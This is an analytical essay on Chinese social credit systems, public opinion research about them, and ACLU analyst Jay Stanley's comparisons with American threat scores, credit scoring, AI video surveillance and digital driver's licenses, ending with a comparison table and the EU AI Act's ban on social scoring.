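Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed people across several regions of China and found that about 80% said they approved of social credit systems. Approval was highest among older people and among wealthier, better-educated and urban people, who might have been expected to worry most about privacy. Kostka concluded that they saw the systems as a source of benefits and a way to promote honest dealing. Some respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a government policy, though that would not easily explain why wealthier people approved most.

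Approval of social credit also depends on what people have heard about it. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. Support fell significantly among students who read about the system's potential for repression. Reading about its role in keeping social order made no difference, perhaps because students had already heard about it. SCCEI's summary of the study, *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, puts the drop at 12% and notes that only 2.8% of 650 state media reports on social credit contained anything negative.

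In a separate nationwide survey of 2,028 internet users, Xu and colleagues found more support for the system among people who had learned about it from state media. That result is harder to interpret because people who already trust the government may both follow its media and approve of its policies. The experiment avoids this problem, but its subjects were college students, who are hardly typical of the country.

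In an experiment reported in *Media framing and public support for China’s social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed Western-style accounts of the system to some of their 1,600 participants in China. These accounts lowered support among people who had been told that the system monitored social behaviour, but not among those who understood it as a check on financial behaviour. Chinese respondents seem to draw much the same distinction as Stanley did between judging whether people pay their debts and judging how they live.

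### The rules since 2022

Beijing has kept working on the system. The government circulated a draft national law in 2022, and the State Council later issued an action plan for 2024 and 2025. The law was still a draft when new national guidelines appeared in March 2025. Ten cities agreed in 2022 to work towards recognising one another's scores, so that someone with a high score in one city could claim benefits in the others. Chen and Grossklags think such an arrangement could let the state influence individuals across the country without creating a single score. Cities with different scales and rules would have to agree on what a good score means, and the two researchers expect legal and technical problems.

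In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study of the use of artificial intelligence in social rating. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), an Indian news agency's account based on a South China Morning Post report, reports that Lin saw real benefits, such as a platform in Anhui province that combines government data to find poor people who need help. But Lin warned that detailed profiles built from people's digital traces could turn a tool for managing risk into one for watching behaviour. Lin also argued that ratings may affect how hospitals, lenders and welfare offices treat people without changing their formal rights.

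According to IANS, Lin's study also describes agencies and local authorities running their own systems, with only a limited number of cities rating residents' behaviour. China still had no national personal score in the autumn of 2026, nearly six years after the deadline in Stanley's essay.

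## Stanley's American comparisons, 2016 to 2026

On 13 January 2016, three months after his essay on China, Stanley published *Eight Problems With Police "Threat Scores"*. It discussed Beware, software that police in Fresno, California, had been trying out to rate how dangerous a person or an address might be. His colleagues at the ACLU of Northern California had obtained records about it.

### Threat scores in Fresno

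Police operators handling an emergency call could run the caller, an address, a named person or a vehicle through Beware, software sold by Intrado. According to the local television station ABC30, Intrado bought billions of pieces of personal information of the kind credit agencies hold and added arrest records. The software also searched property records and social media. Within seconds it produced a profile of everyone linked to the address and a threat score, coloured green, yellow or red. The Cullman Times' *The new way police are surveilling you* (2016), a reprint of the Washington Post story that Stanley was responding to, describes a call about a man threatening his ex-girlfriend. He had a firearm conviction, and the software rated him red. Beware could also score the surrounding addresses, so people might get a score because a neighbour had called the police.

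Intrado kept its formula secret, so outsiders could only guess at it from the results. When city councilman Clinton Olivier asked to see his own rating, he was rated green, but his house was rated yellow. SC Magazine's *Fresno police use threat scores to surveil public* attributed the yellow rating to people who had probably lived there before him. A Fresno woman's score rose because she had tweeted about a card game with "rage" in its title, according to an ABC30 report quoted by the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power.

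Three of Stanley's eight objections concerned accuracy. Commercial records are full of mistakes, and the Federal Trade Commission had found that data brokers promised little about accuracy in their contracts. Software that looks for key words misses sarcasm, jokes and quotations. A wrong score could also get someone killed if it frightened an officer before he or she reached the door. Stanley objected separately that a score might reflect its designers' prejudices, and that secrecy would stop anyone outside the company from finding such faults.

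Publishing the formula would not have answered Stanley's two objections about speech and privacy, because he did not want the police combing through people's online conversations or buying brokers' files at all. The ACLU had found hashtags such as #Blacklivesmatter on a police list of key words to monitor, and someone who knows about such a list may decide not to tweet about a protest. This chilling effect would be just as strong if the software worked perfectly. His remaining objection was that scoring would spread from single calls to whole populations, and from the police to other agencies and private companies. He concluded that the police should not score individuals at all. His points about speech and expansion support that conclusion better than his points about errors, since a company might fix errors.

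Fresno's police chief, Jerry Dyer, defended the software by citing a fatal stabbing. After relatives reported it, officers quickly had the suspect's mobile number and knew which car he was driving, ABC30 reported. The case is a good argument for giving officers information, but the phone number would have been just as useful without a coloured score beside it. The department more or less conceded this. By 26 January it had dropped the scores and limited Beware to internal databases, and a police official told the radio station KVPR (2016) that the scoring had not been worth a fight. *Fresno Police Department Denied Funding for Social Media Monitoring Tool* (Broze, 2018) reports that the city council voted 5 to 0 on 31 March against a five-year contract worth $132,000. Government Technology reported that the vote ended Fresno's use of the software.

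Stanley mentions China once in the post, when he asks at what point American threat scores would begin to resemble its "incipient" citizen scoring, which "threatens to" draw on social media and include "political compliance". This was more careful than his claim in October, when he listed political compliance as something the system already measured. But he still described a single score, and he did not mention the doubts he had added to his essay. He hardly needed the comparison, because there was better evidence that Beware reacted to a tweet about a card game than that Sesame Credit reacted to a post about Tiananmen.

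### An abandoned plan and a private industry

Stanley's main precedent for Beware was CAPPS II, a programme the TSA pushed for under President George W. Bush. It would have used commercial data to check the 100 million Americans who fly each year and rate each one red, yellow or green. The government gave up the idea after a battle of about five years. Officials' wish to rate everyone who flew fits the kind of pull Stanley had described in 2015. Their failure to get the scheme through also fits his view that year that Washington had no chance of openly launching a citizen score soon. He warned that CAPPS II might come "creeping back", and PreCheck was already running background checks on travellers who volunteered for them.

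Edward Hasbrouck, a travel writer and privacy campaigner, has also compared Chinese social credit with how American agencies assess the risk that airline passengers pose. The comparison favours China on one point, because a debtor on the Chinese court's public list knows that paying should end the travel ban, whereas the TSA planned to keep its methods for CAPPS II secret.

For the private sector, Stanley had relied in 2015 on Frank Pasquale, whose book *The Black Box Society* (2015) is about secret scoring by companies. A good American credit score makes it easier to rent a home and get cheaper loans, and some ratings depend on more than the borrower's own repayments. In his post on Beware, Stanley mentioned credit ratings that penalise people for shopping where other customers have bad credit. This is arguably less fair than the penalty for friends' posts that he had described in China,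 because shoppers don't choose a shop's other customers.

Data brokers collect much more, compiling files on nearly all Americans without their consent. They have no particular interest in anyone's politics, but some of their customers might. Intrado bought this kind of data, combined it with arrest records and sold the result to the police, so information gathered for marketing could affect how an armed officer approached someone's door.

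### Cameras that judge

People rarely watch surveillance footage. Guards are expensive, and experts at the Justice Department found that most people's attention fails after 20 minutes of watching a monitor. In *The Dawn of Robot Surveillance* (2019), Stanley argued that artificial intelligence was about to remove these limits. Software could monitor every camera all the time, so footage that had only been stored would be used to evaluate the people in it.

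Anomaly detection best shows Stanley's concern. Developers train the software on large amounts of ordinary footage from one place, and it then flags whatever differs too much from the statistical norm there. People who know this, but don't know what counts as abnormal, are safest if they move and dress like everyone else. Stanley wrote that a more "conformity-inducing system is hard to imagine". Most people correct their own behavior without being punished, which is also how he had thought the citizen score would work.

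Stanley argued that a computer's attention can do harm even when no human is looking, contrary to what some people feel, because people mainly fear what might happen to them afterwards. They talk freely to a doctor who must keep their secrets, but they will be cautious in front of a camera that can summon a security guard.

Such a system could do this even if it worked badly. Vendors often claimed success rates above 90%, but even a 1% error rate would mean about 100 wrong judgements a day in a shopping centre with 10,000 daily visitors. Stanley was especially sceptical of software that claims to read emotions. He cited a review of more than a thousand papers that found no scientific support for the assumption that you can readily tell how someone feels from their face. Much of his evidence about what cameras could do came from sales material and research papers, and he warned that a lot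 of it was hype. The report is therefore a better guide to what companies and governments wanted than to what they had in 2019.

He wanted governments to use the technology only if elected bodies approved it after public debate, and he wanted those bodies to forbid using it to generate suspicion about the public at large. He argued that cameras should not flag legal behaviour, such as wearing certain clothes, as suspicious, and that people should not have to guess how a camera might classify them. The report mentions China once, near the end, for its surveillance of Uyghurs in the city of Kashgar, and does not mention social credit.

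### Licenses the state can switch off

A state's motor vehicle agency issues a digital driver's license, the holder keeps it on a phone, and a verifier, such as a shop assistant or a police officer, checks it. The agency signs the file with a secret digital key, and the verifier can use a matching public key offline to confirm that nobody has altered it. In an online design, the phone sends only a token and the verifier asks the agency for the holder's details, so the agency can learn whenever the holder uses the license.

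In *Identity Crisis* (2021), Stanley accepted that such a license could improve privacy. Unlike a plastic card, it could let a drinker prove to a bartender that they were over 21 without revealing their birthday or address. But he expected demands for ID to multiply, borrowing the internet pioneer Brad Templeton's reasoning that the easier it is to show identification, the more often people will ask for it. A website that now has to ask for a photograph of a plastic card could show a button instead.

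Stanley also worried that the license might come to hold other information, such as parking fines, credit scores and the result of a PreCheck background check. He imagined every unpaid fee or overdue library book leading to enforcement through an app on the person's phone. This resembles China's joint punishment, but Stanley did not make the comparison, and the report does not mention China.

His safeguards were mostly technical, because a later government can change a policy more easily than a design. Licenses should work offline, the agency should not be able to cancel them remotely, and neither the agency nor the verifiers should be able to link one use to another. He also proposed a "right to paper", which would require businesses to accept physical documents on equal terms. The ACLU's *Digital ID State Legislative Recommendations* (2024) urged states to consider whether an ID should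 "phone home" to its issuer at every check. In June 2025, the ACLU announced in *Digital Identity Leaders and Privacy Experts Sound the Alarm on Invasive ID Systems* that more than 80 organisations and experts opposed such designs.

On 5 January 2026, Stanley warned in *How to Give the Government New Power to "Un-Person" Someone* about digital IDs that a state can revoke remotely. If the state also lets shops, websites and employers demand that ID for everything, an official who revokes it can cut a person off from accounts, services and work all at once. States have always been able to cancel a plastic license, but the holder usually keeps the card, and a bartender can't tell that it has been canceled.

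To show that officials would use such a power, Stanley pointed to April 2025, when the Trump administration moved 6,000 immigrants with valid social security numbers into a file for dead people. They could no longer work legally, receive benefits or use banks. This is strong evidence that officials would be willing, but it also shows that the government could already do something very similar without a digital license, so refusing to build one would not remove the danger. The least certain part of his argument is that many places would insist on seeing a digital ID, since cancelling one does little harm if few do.

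In the post, Stanley mentions China only as a country that may have helped write the technical standard for these licenses. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would not disclose who sat on the drafting committee, and Stanley thought it fair to assume that China and Russia did until ISO showed otherwise. The secrecy was a good reason to distrust the standard but poor evidence of who wrote it. As in 2015, he filled a gap in the evidence with an alarming guess about China, although this time he told readers he was guessing.

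Utah adopted some of what he wanted. Its new law, which he reviewed in *Utah Passes Nation's Strongest Digital Identity Bill* (2026), bans designs that let the state track the use of an ID and allows revocation only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. It also imposes a "duty of loyalty" that bars agencies, wallet companies and verifiers from using the ID system against a person's best interests. But the law does not make remote revocation technically impossible, clearly limit when a company may ask for ID, or let individuals sue under it.

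Stanley made the argument to a House subcommittee on 15 July 2026. In his testimony, *Emerging Fraud Threats and the Evolving Fraud Landscape* (2026), he warned of a "checkpoint society" in which people must constantly prove who they are. An estimated 20 states had already introduced digital licenses. He asked Congress to require IDs that issuers cannot track, to limit when businesses may demand them and to protect people who prefer a physical card.

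The hearing was about fraud, and Stanley argued that digital IDs would do little to reduce it. The government's auditors had estimated improper payments of $186 billion in 2025, but 82% were overpayments to people or organisations entitled to some payment. If that percentage refers to money, the other 18% comes to about $33 billion. That is a lot to dismiss, though better identity checks would presumably prevent only part of it. The testimony does not name China, though Stanley said "authoritarian governments" appeared to have sat on the ISO committee.

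### How well the comparison holds

Stanley's American examples differ from one another as much as they do from anything in China. The table compares three of them with China's judgment defaulter list.

| | Chinese defaulter list | Beware in Fresno | American credit score | Digital driver's license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | Failure to comply with a court judgment | Arrest and property records, brokers' files, social media | Mainly borrowing and repayment | Identity details, and in some designs a record of each use |
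| Who decides | A court | A company's software, then the police | Credit bureaus and lenders | A state agency |
| What a person may lose | Flights, fast trains, some jobs and school places | Safety, if officers arrive expecting violence | Cheaper loans, sometimes a tenancy | The means to prove who they are |
| How to appeal or leave | Pay, or ask the court to correct a mistake | No way to check the secret formula; the council ended the scheme | See the file and dispute mistakes | Use a plastic card where people accept it |

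China's penalties are by far the harshest of those that people have actually suffered. But Beware drew on more of a person's life than the Chinese court's list does, and gave that person less explanation. Fresno in 2015 is a better example than the Chinese court of the secret scoring based on social media that an American might associate with China.

Defenders of the American arrangements can reply that these scores are separate, mostly private and open to legal challenge. A low credit score does not keep anyone off a train. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can see their credit files and dispute mistakes, and a lender that refuses someone because of a report has to say so. These are good arguments against the claim that the United States already has a citizen score, but weaker ones against Stanley's narrower claim that institutions are drifting toward one. Intrado had already brought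 private data into police work, and a digital ID that everyone asks to see would make it easier to join separate records. The right to correct a credit report was also little help to someone whose threat score came from a secret formula.

The worry extends beyond civil liberties groups like the ACLU. The Tenth Amendment Center also objected to Beware, and writers at the conservative Heritage Foundation and the free-market R Street Institute have made similar comparisons between American practices and Chinese social credit.

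In *The Chinese Social Credit System* (2019), the legal scholars Daithí Mac Síthigh and Mathias Siems treat the Chinese programme as one example of the wider growth of ratings, alongside consumer credit scores and the ratings on eBay, Uber and Airbnb. On this view, the important difference between ratings is how far their effects reach. A passenger with a bad Uber rating may struggle to get an Uber, while one unpaid bill can affect many parts of a Chinese debtor's life.

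The EU's AI Act applies a similar test. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that score people on their social behaviour or personal traits if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did. The ban covers companies as well as governments, but leaves ordinary credit scoring legal. It might not cover the Chinese defaulter list, because a court can list a debtor and an airline can refuse to sell him a ticket without using AI.
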